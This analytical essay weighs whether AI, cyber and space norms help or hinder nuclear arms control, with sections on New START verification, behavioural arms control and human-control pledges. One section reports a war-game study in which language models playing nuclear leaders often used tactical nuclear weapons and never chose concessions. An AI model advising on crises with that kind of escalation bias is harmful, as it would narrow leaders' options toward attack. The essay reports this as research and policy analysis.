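A promise of human control over nuclear weapons does none of this. Every nuclear-armed state could keep that promise and still load more warheads onto its missiles. The treaty also had gaps: it counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, and it did not limit warheads in storage, missile defences or Chinese weapons. Technology norms might cover some of these gaps, but they would not give either side a count of the other's warheads.

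The count kept some value after inspections ended. In January 2025 the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, though it might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly for part of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Satellites can find a silo but can't show how many warheads are on its missile. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* predicted that confidence in the warhead figure would decline over time without notifications and inspections.

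The dates are also the best evidence against the claim that AI diplomacy undermined nuclear verification. Inspections stopped because of the pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them, saying travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. It called off the commission's meeting over the state of relations with Washington, and when it suspended the treaty in February 2023 it accused the United States of seeking its "strategic defeat". None of this had anything to do with AI, and inspections had already been stopped for almost three years when 2023 began, the year of the first REAIM summit document. AI norms therefore did not cause the old treaty's breakdown, though they may have affected the search for a new one. The dates can't rule out that talks on cyber and space rules contributed to the breakdown, because those talks are older.

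### From fewer weapons to better conduct

For decades, warhead limits made it easy to tell whether American and Russian arms control was working. The limit fell from 6,000 to 2,200, and then to 1,550 under New START, although the counting rules differed and the real cuts were smaller than these figures suggest. There is no comparable number for conduct, but a government can report that it held a dialogue, published principles and trained its officers in them. If enough of its reporting takes this form, other governments may stop asking about the size of its arsenal, and a state can still claim a good record while adding a hundred warheads a year.

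The older complaint about risk reduction is similar. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa press the nuclear powers to disarm through the New Agenda Coalition. The coalition told a 2024 NPT meeting that much recent discussion had been about risk reduction. It agreed that the dangers urgently needed reducing, but said the approach "has left us with significant questions" (New Agenda Coalition, 2024).

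In the working paper *Failure by the nuclear-weapon States to progress their nuclear disarmament obligations* (2024), the New Agenda Coalition argues that nuclear-armed states' failure to disarm is part of what makes the world dangerous. This answers those states' frequent claim that they can't disarm while the world is so dangerous. On the coalition's view, a hotline may be worth having, but it addresses a result of the failure to disarm rather than the failure itself, and a government can't count it towards a disarmament commitment it hasn't met. An AI pledge that doesn't mention nuclear weapons would be an even weaker substitute for disarmament.

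The dispute is partly about definitions. UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a compendium from the UN's disarmament research institute, treats stockpile cuts and arms control as forms of risk reduction, alongside hotlines and declarations about doctrine. This definition could protect cuts by keeping them among the measures that count as risk reduction. It could also let a government take all the other measures, make no cuts, and still accurately report that it is reducing nuclear risk.

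If success is being redefined, official texts should show commitments on conduct replacing commitments on weapons. One example fits this pattern. In 2022 the five NPT nuclear powers declared that their ultimate goal was a world without nuclear weapons. The nuclear passage of the Shenzhen declaration keeps their statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and adds a dialogue on risks and proliferation, but leaves out the goal. This is weak evidence, because the omission may only reflect what three leaders could agree on in one short meeting. Demands for disarmament have also continued. A United Nations document from the current NPT review cycle records both deep concern about the lack of progress and requests for a separate body on disarmament at the 2026 conference.

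The best answer to this mechanism is that conduct may deserve more weight than it used to get. Woolf argues that, with no treaties in force, nuclear-armed states have to rely more on norms to manage their competition, and could start by repeating their past statements about its dangers. A war could also start by accident whether each side has 1,550 warheads or 2,200. The two standards conflict only if governments use one to avoid the other. Non-nuclear states suspect that they will, which is reasonable given how long those states have been waiting.

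### The argument for binding limits

People who want a new treaty disagree about which countries it should include. Kroenig and Marine argue that China's rise as a third major nuclear power makes treaties between Washington and Moscow structurally inadequate, and they want three-way arms control. They don't expect an agreement soon, but they think negotiating could still serve American interests, according to the Atlantic Council's *Marine published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on trilateral arms* (2026).

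In the brief for the same think tank, Albertson proposes starting with a treaty with Russia alone. It would run for five years, with an option for five more. Both sides would exchange data on their entire arsenals, and inspectors would visit warhead storage sites, which New START did not allow. Albertson wants the treaty to be legally binding so that it can survive changes in domestic politics and defence ministries help shape it. Under a separate proposal, all five NPT nuclear powers would be asked for information and limited access, and other countries would see which of them refused.

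Albertson is a committed supporter of binding treaties but, surprisingly, argues that numerical ceilings are "either wholly unnecessary" or could be higher than New START's, because Washington wants room to respond to China. Each side could also withdraw if the development it fears most went too far, meaning Chinese nuclear expansion for the United States and American missile defence for Russia. Both are already under way, so either side might withdraw early. If even a committed supporter of binding treaties cares more about inspections than about ceilings, it is harder to blame technology norms for the move away from counting weapons.

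Albertson also deliberately leaves AI out of the treaty, and sorts proposals by purpose. Substantive proposals are meant to produce an agreement that solves a near-term security problem. Aspirational ones are meant to set a standard that others will feel pressed to meet, and performative ones are meant to score points. A proposal's legal form doesn't determine its category. Albertson's references here include the draft treaty on space weapons from China and Russia, which would be binding if adopted, while a political statement can be substantive.

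Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes a statement of that kind, in which the American, Russian and Chinese presidents would each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers as long as the other two did. By Lewis's count, the United States had 659 and Russia 540 when they last exchanged figures, in September 2022. China has about 492, or 642 if it loads every launcher. No country would have to dismantle anything, and they could do the counting by satellite. The pledge would not limit warheads, and its rules would be awkward to apply to China's empty silos, but Lewis mainly wants it to allow time for talks.

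In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this deal needs no inspectors, so fear of revealing too much can't explain a refusal. It would also be nearly as easy to announce as a set of AI principles. If the three governments turn it down, the simplest explanation is that at least one of them wants the option of going above 700. Displacement would be the better explanation only if one of them had been ready to make the pledge and lost interest once it had a technology agreement to announce.

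## The case that technology norms open a way to nuclear measures

If Washington, Moscow and Beijing won't promise to stay below a number of launchers that none of them has reached, a better-drafted nuclear treaty is unlikely to persuade them. Perry World House starts from a similar position in its November 2026 paper on AI and nuclear risk. It doubts that a model of arms control built for two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear "peers", and it considers the disputes that could lead these countries to war too difficult to settle for now. It also warns that domestic politics could block a treaty even if negotiators agreed on one.

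Concern about AI has brought governments together and already led to modest progress on nuclear risk. Perry World House suspects that agreement may be easier on AI's role in nuclear forces than on the rest of AI or the rest of nuclear policy. This is plausible because no government gains if a software error starts a nuclear war, whereas governments compete for advantage in most uses of AI, and China won't discuss its warheads.

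The argument is strongest in its modest form. If the realistic alternative is no nuclear agreement, technology talks are worth holding even if they are unlikely to lead to one, as long as they raise the chance and do little harm elsewhere.

### Behavioural arms control

Kühn and Williams (2024) argue in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* that classical nuclear arms control is dead. The rivalry now includes China, which was never part of the earlier agreements. Governments now believe that technologies such as AI may decide future wars, and AI may not suit the kind of limits that negotiators once placed on missiles. Partisanship in Congress has also made it hard for any American president to conclude a formal agreement and keep it.

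Kühn and Williams propose behavioural arms control, which they define as informal initiatives that reduce military risks by restraining actions that can lead to escalation, rather than capabilities. Governments would make joint or unilateral declarations instead of treaties. The declarations would cover exercises, deployments and other conduct across several nuclear and non-nuclear domains. Countries without nuclear weapons could take part. Kühn and Williams insist that the initiatives must produce "meaningful constraints", and hope they will serve as a bridge until limits on weapons become possible again.

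One of their models is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives at the end of the Cold War, in which Washington and Moscow each announced cuts to their short-range nuclear weapons. The cuts were unequal, and neither side waited for a treaty. Other models include the European confidence-building measures of the 1980s and 1990s, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and a 1988 agreement to give notice of long-range missile launches.

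The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are the best evidence that governments can cut nuclear weapons through informal promises rather than a treaty. But Washington and Moscow made those promises as their rivalry was ending, while the rivalry between China and the United States has been growing. The initiatives also don't show that rules on conduct lead to cuts.

Kühn and Williams propose many steps for China and the United States. The table lists the main ones and adds how each government might learn that the other had broken a commitment.

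| Proposed step | Domain | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| No cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, and no attacks on early-warning satellites, early in a crisis | Cyber, space | A satellite failure would be obvious, though perhaps not its cause; a network intrusion could stay hidden |
| No cyberattacks on ports, power grids or hospitals | Cyber | The damage would be visible, the culprit perhaps not |
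| No handing of certain nuclear command decisions to AI without human oversight | AI | Probably only through spying |
| No further tests of weapons that enter low orbit and come down from an unexpected direction | Nuclear, space | Tracking the launch and flight |
| Advance notice of ballistic missile launches | Nuclear | Warning sensors would pick up an unannounced launch |
| Limits on producing fissile material for warheads | Nuclear | Watching the plants, and more reliably by inspecting them |
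| An American statement that the two countries are vulnerable to each other's retaliation | Nuclear | Contrary statements, or forces plainly built for a disarming strike |

Much of this list concerns nuclear weapons directly, and those steps are generally easier to check than the ones on AI and cyber. Kühn and Williams want to offer Beijing a mixed set of proposals, from which each side could pick what suits it, rather than have governments settle AI first and hope that nuclear restraint follows. They also want Washington to keep seeking reductions with Russia in the meantime.

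Kühn and Williams acknowledge that the word "responsible" causes difficulties. The United States and its allies have led most recent initiatives on responsible conduct, including NATO's principles on military AI and a British-sponsored UN resolution on space, both from 2021. Informal rules constrain powerful states less than treaties do, so other countries may suspect that the rules mainly serve the countries that wrote them. Kühn and Williams reply that Washington needs the support of countries such as India, South Africa and Brazil, which could demand a say in what counts as responsible.

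That bargain would not win over China, which objects to codes written by blocs of countries. To persuade China, Kühn and Williams rely on its desire for prestige. American-Soviet summits once made arms control look like something responsible great powers did, and China wants to be recognized as such a power, particularly by developing countries. Kühn and Williams hope Beijing and Washington will compete to make the more attractive proposals. But Beijing could earn the same recognition without any agreement by proposing things it knows Washington will reject.

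They have doubts of their own. China may not want bilateral arms control in any form, and if it does, it and the United States may want different kinds. American allies such as South Korea and Australia might also fear that China would use an agreement to divide them from Washington.

### Guardrails without limits on development

Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, takes competition between the great powers as given and argues that arms control should put guardrails around the most destabilising uses of AI, cyber capabilities and other new technologies. It should not try to stop these powers from developing the technologies or building them into their forces. For example, a government could keep its offensive cyber units but promise not to use them against another country's nuclear command systems, which would restrict it much less than a ban would.

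In this scheme, treaties suit things that states can count or declare. Péczeli cites a missile defence proposal by Linton Brooks, a former head of the American nuclear weapons agency. The United States and Russia would exchange plans covering a period such as ten years, showing how many interceptors each would have and where. They would update the plans annually and give ample notice of any change, perhaps three years. The treaty would not limit interceptors, but Moscow would know what to expect. A version that included China would ease Beijing's uncertainty about Golden Dome.

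States can't count AI and cyber capabilities in this way, so Péczeli recommends informal commitments instead. Governments can agree on these faster, don't have to ratify them, and can adjust them as the technology changes. But governments can also abandon them more easily, and cheating is harder to detect.

Péczeli is less hopeful than Kühn and Williams about diplomacy alone. Péczeli thinks the conditions for arms control have been largely missing for fifteen years, and that Russia and China have little reason to negotiate while they think they can outcompete the United States. Péczeli therefore recommends that Washington strengthen its forces and keep offering talks. If that is right, the balance of power will do more to persuade Beijing to negotiate than any set of AI principles.

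Péczeli's toolkit also includes export controls on AI hardware, training data and trained models for military use. These controls may slow a rival, but China already complains that technology barriers hold back its development, so tighter controls could spoil the talks that the other tools require.

### Practice in negotiating

Technology talks could lead to nuclear measures by giving rivals practice in reaching agreements, for example on whom to call about an accident and how quickly. *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, proposes that the United States and China add AI-caused emergencies to their crisis communication protocols and exercises. It also argues that the 2024 human-control commitment showed that major powers could agree on AI and nuclear weapons.

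In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel for what Washington calls "super intelligence". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls these confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. Lonergan argues that they are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI and include no means of enforcement or verification.

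One objection is that such talks may never get to weapons. China already exchanges launch notifications with Russia, and the United States agreed to do so with Moscow in 1988. China and the United States therefore both know how a notification system works, so lack of practice can't be the main reason they don't have one with each other.

Technology talks may also give practice to people who don't negotiate about nuclear weapons. The American proposal for an AI incident channel came up at a meeting in New York between the treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier. Any trust they built may not carry over to the military officers and arms control officials who would have to negotiate about missiles.

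Talks also depend on politics. The United States and Russia began a Strategic Stability Dialogue in 2021, with technical working groups meant to prepare for future arms control. The two countries met three times before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and then the meetings stopped. This dialogue was about nuclear weapons from the start. AI talks have further to go and could easily end before they reach the subject.

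Practice in negotiating over AI is a much better reason to expect risk reduction, such as launch notifications, than arms control in the strict sense, such as limits on weapons. Suppose, using invented odds, that AI talks have a 60% chance of lasting five years, that talks which last have a 40% chance of leading to notifications, and that notifications reached this way have a 10% chance of leading to limits. The chance of notifications by this route is then 24%, and the chance of limits is 2.4%. Even these figures overstate the talks' effect, because the two countries might have agreed on notifications anyway.

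### Comparing fears without counting warheads

Chatham House also proposes that the two governments exchange threat assessments. One would explain what it thinks a particular new system can do, especially one that uses AI, and how it might contribute to nuclear escalation, and the other would comment or correct it. Neither would have to mention its nuclear stockpile. They could do the same for space, where the United States worries that China may station weapons in orbit and China worries about Golden Dome.

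Such an exchange could nevertheless affect stockpiles. In the earlier example, a country needs 500 warheads instead of 200 if its enemy's missile defences improve. If the enemy convinces the country that they have not improved, the country loses its reason for the extra 300, even though the two have not discussed its arsenal.

Beijing would probably discount what Washington said about its missile defences, because Washington would have reason to play them down whether they were good or bad. Péczeli describes a way round this problem for Russia, which fears that American SM-3 interceptors in Europe could catch its intercontinental missiles. The United States could invite Russian observers to flight tests and let them use their own instruments to measure the interceptors' speed when their motors burn out. The Russians could then see for themselves if the interceptors were too slow to catch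 the missiles, but nobody has a comparable way to show what military software can't do.

Honest answers could also make things worse, because a government that learns its rival's new system works better than it thought may decide to build more warheads. The exchange can slow a build-up only where an exaggerated fear is driving it, and outsiders can't tell how far that is the case in China. But even a conversation that confirmed some fears might steer both countries away from the most dangerous responses.

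### Closing a path to escalation

A technology norm might also make a future nuclear limit safer to accept, even if it didn't lead to further talks. A government that gives up missiles needs to know that its remaining ones would survive an attack and receive its orders. Péczeli points out that modern nuclear command systems depend on computers for almost everything. An intruder in those systems during a crisis could make leaders doubt their warning data, or fear that they must use their weapons quickly or lose them.

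In the same example, a more effective first strike doubled the arsenal the country needed. If hacking was what made the strike more effective, a norm that reliably kept hackers out of command systems would bring the required arsenal back to its original size. The country might then accept a low ceiling that it couldn't accept before.

But military planners can't rely on a promise that nobody can check, and Péczeli concedes that a ban on cyber operations against nuclear forces would be hard to verify. Péczeli suggests that states could encourage compliance by threatening to respond in kind. That threat may deter attacks, but carrying it out would mean a second attack on a nuclear command system during a crisis that the first attack had already worsened.

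*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, helps explain why verification is so difficult here. It argues that arms control works best when a military technology is easy to distinguish from civilian ones and has few other uses. AI meets neither condition, so the paper expects arms control for AI in general to fail. This supports Péczeli's narrow guardrails over broad limits on AI, but it doesn't make the guardrails easier to verify.

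Péczeli also recommends that governments harden their command systems and add backups, which reduces the share of the force that an attacker could disable, regardless of what the attacker has promised. A norm could still reduce the danger of war by keeping some intruders out during a crisis, but good backups are probably a stronger reason than a norm to accept fewer warheads.

### Why governments may put off the rules

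None of this helps if governments don't adopt the norms. Perry World House lists among the obstacles the desire to keep options open while a technology is new, and cites *The Opacity Trap*, a 2026 article by the political scientist Justin Key Canfil on why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Arms control mostly deals with weapons that at least one side already has, and Canfil (2019) argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* that a failure to foresee the dangers is only part of the reason.

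The rest of the explanation is secrecy. A country that leads in some technology hides its work so that others can't copy it. Its rivals hide theirs too, so the leader can't tell how far behind they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or in service. Canfil models this as a process in which countries learn about each other as they compete. The evidence is data on agreements since 1850 and two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea.

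A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, gives the idea. A new weapon is worth 10 a year to the country that has it alone. Once its rival has it too, it costs each of them 5 a year. If the lead lasts *L* years, the weapon's value to the leader over a decade is

10*L* − 5(10 − *L*)

A ban gives the leader a payoff of zero, so the leader should want one only if its lead will last less than about three years and four months. Suppose it thinks leads of two years and eight years are equally likely. It then expects to gain 25 from the weapon, so it turns down the ban. If the lead turns out to be two years, the leader ends up 20 worse off than with a ban, and both countries have the weapon by the time it finds out. To choose the ban at the start, it would have to be about 78% sure that its lead was the shorter one. This fits Canfil's conclusion that early limits appeal only to unusually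 foresighted states that have reason to expect a short lead.

The logic counts most against rules that ban developing a technology. Rules on conduct let both countries keep the technology, so they have less to fear from agreeing too soon, though they may still hesitate to rule out uses they don't yet understand. Péczeli suggests starting with things that states have already decided not to do. The United States, for example, has decided against nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons and against destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Such promises are easy for a country that has already made the decision, but they may require a real sacrifice from its rival. Washington also has no plans to deploy weapons that attack from low orbit, whereas China tested one in 2021, so a joint pledge against them would mainly constrain China.

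Perry World House considers such obstacles real but often overstated. It answers the complaint that AI changes too fast for diplomacy by arguing that armed forces absorb technology slowly. They have to write doctrine, train people and change routines, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that stay in flux for years. This is a good answer to the fear that rules will be out of date on arrival, but a weaker one to Canfil, because slow absorption also prolongs the period when governments don't know what AI is worth to them in war and have most reason to wait.

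Its other reply is that private companies develop much of the technology, so many of the standards and tests for AI are already partly public. Negotiators can refer to these more easily than to secret military programmes. This openness should also weaken Canfil's trap, since each government can see more of what the other country's companies have achieved.

Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* focuses more on the risk from companies. It describes the leading AI laboratories as able to change global security faster than governments can design rules, partly because their decisions about releasing models can affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. An agreement between two defence ministries would not address this. For nuclear command systems, though, Perry World House's argument is stronger, because the armed forces decide what to install regardless of what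 companies release.

### What would show that the route works

The best early test of whether technology norms open a way to nuclear measures is probably an agreement between China and the United States to notify each other of missile launches. It would be a nuclear measure, each side could check the other's compliance, and China already has such an arrangement with Russia. Kühn and Williams noted in 2024 that Washington was reportedly considering such an agreement with China.

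Such an agreement would support the case only if technology talks had helped bring it about. The evidence might be a working group that moved from discussing AI incidents to discussing missile launches, or a text that reused procedures from the AI talks. If the two governments agreed on notifications as part of a settlement over Taiwan, the AI talks would deserve little credit.

The other mechanisms would produce different evidence. If exchanging threat assessments works, one of the governments should change a plan, for example by publishing a schedule for its interceptors or slowing the construction of silos. If a cyber norm makes nuclear limits safer, officials who used to reject limits because of hacking should drop that objection.

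Failure is harder to recognise, because supporters can always say that the talks need more time. Suppose the chance of a new nuclear measure is 15% a year if the route works and 5% if it doesn't. Someone who starts out thinking the route is 50% likely to work should still give it a 36% chance after five years without a measure, and a 25% chance after ten. Attendance lists and agendas would settle the matter sooner. If the AI dialogue meets regularly for several years and neither government sends anyone responsible for nuclear weapons, there is little reason to expect a nuclear agreement from it.

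## What a promise of human control over nuclear weapons achieves

Four of the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have promised that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, however their armed forces use AI elsewhere. This promise is more directly about nuclear weapons than any other norm on AI, cyber or space, so if any such norm can serve the purpose of a nuclear arms control measure, this one should. How much it achieves depends on its wording, because AI can influence a nuclear decision well before a leader makes it.

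### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise of human control over nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* quotes a White House statement in which the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The statement did not define human control or specify how either country would show it was keeping the promise.

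In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement at the UN, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise of "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration was in office by then, so the American promise had survived a change of president, at least on paper.

All three had also endorsed the document from the 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, which affirmed human control where AI is used in nuclear command. The other two permanent members of the Security Council, China and Russia, did not endorse it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI. China has therefore made the narrow promise but not the broad one. The passage on human control in its white paper doesn't mention nuclear weapons. When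 the General Assembly listed existing promises in December 2025, it quoted the other four permanent members but had no promise from Russia to quote.

The words "informing and executing" make a practical difference. Suppose a leader orders engineers to build a system that launches missiles automatically if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the capital. Because people decided to build the system and switched it on, a government could argue that it had kept human control over "the decision". The broader wording makes that argument much harder, because no person would take part in executing the decision.

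### From the sensor to the launch crew

A nuclear command system consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warnings and either order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Officials often call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications.

Suppose a satellite registers a burst of heat over a foreign missile field. A missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. In that time, operators have to decide whether the heat came from a missile, check the satellite data against radar and intelligence reports, and judge whether the country is under attack. Staff then present the leader with possible responses. If the leader orders one, the order has to reach the crews in a form they can recognise as genuine.

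AI could enter at any of these steps. The last two columns of the table compare the promises.

| Step | What AI might do | American-Chinese promise | American, British and French promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell missile launches from fires, sunlight or space rockets | Not covered | Covered if critical |
| Data fusion | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture | Not covered | Covered if critical |
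| Assessment | Estimate whether an attack is real, who launched it and what will follow | Not covered | Covered if critical |
| Options | Draft and rank possible responses | Not covered | Covered if critical |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Transmission | Find a working route for the order and confirm that it arrived | Not clearly covered | Covered if critical |

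The American-Chinese promise clearly covers one of the six steps. The broader promise could cover all six, but each government decides for itself which actions are critical and what counts as involvement. A government could count an engineer's monthly check of a detection program as involvement, even though it would not help during a half-hour warning.

*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026) distinguishes command and control proper, meaning the authority to direct nuclear forces, from the hardware and software through which people exercise it. The abbreviation tends to blur the two. Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, admits the distinction may sound pedantic, but thinks advanced AI has made it more important because AI can affect each in different ways. The promise by Biden and Xi is about authority,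 while most of the openings for AI in the table are in the hardware and software.

Some AI systems that could influence a decision to use nuclear weapons are outside the nuclear command system. Shanahan expects AI to spread through conventional intelligence, surveillance and decision-support systems, which shape what nuclear commanders know. An AI system that tracks ordinary troop movements might report that an enemy is preparing for a major war, and a leader who has just read that report will probably take an ambiguous missile warning more seriously. A government could face this risk even if it kept AI out of its nuclear command system entirely.

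### When the officer agrees with the machine

Shanahan argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI speeding up decisions, acting on people's behalf, and shaping what commanders believe, rather than from giving it authority over nuclear weapons. The familiar danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. Shanahan also warns of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious. The term suggests a commander whose whole picture of events comes through AI, with no separate source to contradict it.

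A person can only catch a machine's mistake with some independent reason to doubt it. Suppose a warning system produces *f* false alarms over some period and officers reject a share *r* of them. The number that reach the leader as apparent attacks is

*f* × (1 − *r*)

In a hypothetical example, an old system produces 10 false alarms, and officers who examine the sensor data themselves reject nine, so one reaches the leader. A new AI system produces only five, but it gives officers a confident summary instead of the data. Because the summary is usually right, they come to reject only one of the five false alarms, and four reach the leader. The leader therefore faces four times as many false alarms, even though the new system produces fewer and people are still in charge.

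If the new system instead cut false alarms to fewer than 1.25, fewer would get through than before, even if officers hardly ever objected. Anyone who opposes AI in warning systems has to take this possibility seriously, particularly as tired and frightened people also make mistakes. (Officers can also be too sceptical and dismiss a real attack, which the formula ignores.) But a government would find it hard to show that its system was that good, because there are no recordings of real nuclear missile attacks to test it on, and the false alarms that matter most are probably ones nobody has seen before.

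Time is the other source of pressure. If software cuts the analysis from ten minutes to four, the leader could have six more minutes to think, or planners could use that time to launch sooner, before incoming missiles arrive. Both arrangements comply with a promise that a human will decide.

### What language models did in simulated crises

The King's College London study *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of what AI advice in a nuclear crisis might look like. In the study, three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included tests of an alliance, competition for resources, fear of a first strike, and threats to a regime's survival.

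On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange, and each chose before seeing the other's choice for that turn. To simulate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was accidental.

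The percentages below are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each column counts the games in which a model reached that level or a higher one. All-out war was rarer than it may appear from the table. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which the simulation's accidents escalated to the maximum.

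Deadlines appeared to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in every appearance with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a leader who receives a missile warning also faces a deadline.

The result most relevant to human control is that no model, in any game, chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. If a system like this drew up options for a real leader, the leader would still choose freely, but from a list that might include several kinds of attack and no way to back down.

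The models could also misjudge their opponents. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. It wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then escalated by threatening strategic strikes and won.

The study does not show what would happen in an actual command system. The models played leaders in a game, rather than advising a person who could question or ignore them. No people played the same games for comparison, although Payne cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Every game ended with a winner, which gave the models less reason to concede than a president facing nuclear war would have. Each model appeared 14 times, so one different game would change a percentage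 in the table by about seven points. Newer models have since replaced the three tested, and they might behave better or worse.

So the study is weak evidence about how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. It is better evidence that governments shouldn't assume a language model's advice will be cautious, and that they should test the options and assessments a model produces as well as restrict its authority.

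### The UN resolution

Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. The resulting resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is broader than the promise by Biden and Xi. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons until countries eliminate the weapons. This demand covers every row of the first table. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other countries voluntarily how they carry out those policies. The preamble mentions automation bias, invented outputs and shortened time for decisions.

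The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). RSIS (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained. China and Pakistan were not among the nine opponents, so they presumably abstained. This section takes the reasons for these votes from the joint American, British and French statement and from automatic transcripts of the committee debate (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* and *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, both 2025).

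| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text said too little about AI's potential benefits; their own promise of human control stood |
| Russia | Against | The initiative was premature, because governments have not agreed what AI or human control means, and the subject belongs in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among nuclear powers |
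| India | Abstained | Humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI might improve command systems and the concepts need more work |
| China, Pakistan | Presumably abstained | None in their speeches before the vote |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None in their speeches before the vote |

None of the governments that explained their votes argued for letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted against a text whose central demand resembles what they say they already do. The US vote fits a wider change in policy. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States also opposed that year's general resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024, and warned against "centralized control over a critical technology". But that change does not explain the votes of Britain and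 France, which neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it. They seem to have objected specifically to other countries making demands about nuclear command.

Russia's complaint about definitions has some merit. Switzerland voted for the resolution but said it did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons or explain how the follow-up should work. Without an agreed definition, a government can endorse human control without changing anything it does. Russia treated this as a reason to wait, though it could also justify starting talks on definitions.

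Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the text's ambition in search of agreement, only for the nuclear-weapon states to reject it. Mexico had told the committee that the draft created no new process and needed no money. RSIS nonetheless calls the resolution a key platform for dialogue. That seems generous, because the only follow-up the text guaranteed was a place on the Assembly's provisional agenda for autumn 2026. The general resolution did lead to a meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026, where governments and non-governmental organisations discussed military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

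### Did anyone call it a distraction?

This debate was a natural place for governments to object if they expected a promise of human control to displace nuclear measures. Several came close to making that objection, but no speaker in the transcripts opposed the resolution on the ground that AI distracts from other nuclear business.

Iran and Zimbabwe voted for the resolution but said that risk reduction cannot replace disarmament, a reservation the resolution itself contains. Russia objected to separating AI from the rest of strategic stability. If anything, it wanted AI tied more closely to other nuclear issues, although insisting on addressing them all together is also a convenient way to avoid any agreement.

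The American delegation told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia for refusing meaningful arms control. This comes closest to the argument that norms displace arms control, but the Americans were speaking about the committee's nuclear resolutions in general.

Two governments did warn of distraction, but about a proposal by Brazil and Norway for a group of experts to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. Egypt voted for the group but warned that nuclear-weapon states could abuse the discussion to distract from disarmament or delay it. Russia voted against the group and said that it would divert money and staff. The clearest warnings about displacement in this debate therefore concerned verification, which is closely tied to traditional arms control. Neither government made this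 objection to the AI resolution, either because they didn't see it as a distraction or because they didn't think the point worth making, though that doesn't prove the resolution was harmless.

### Why nobody can check

A New START inspector could count covered warheads without learning how they worked. There is no obvious equivalent for checking human control. The equipment could look the same whether the officer weighed the evidence or approved whatever appeared on the screen. Inspectors could examine the software, but the host could install a different version after they left.

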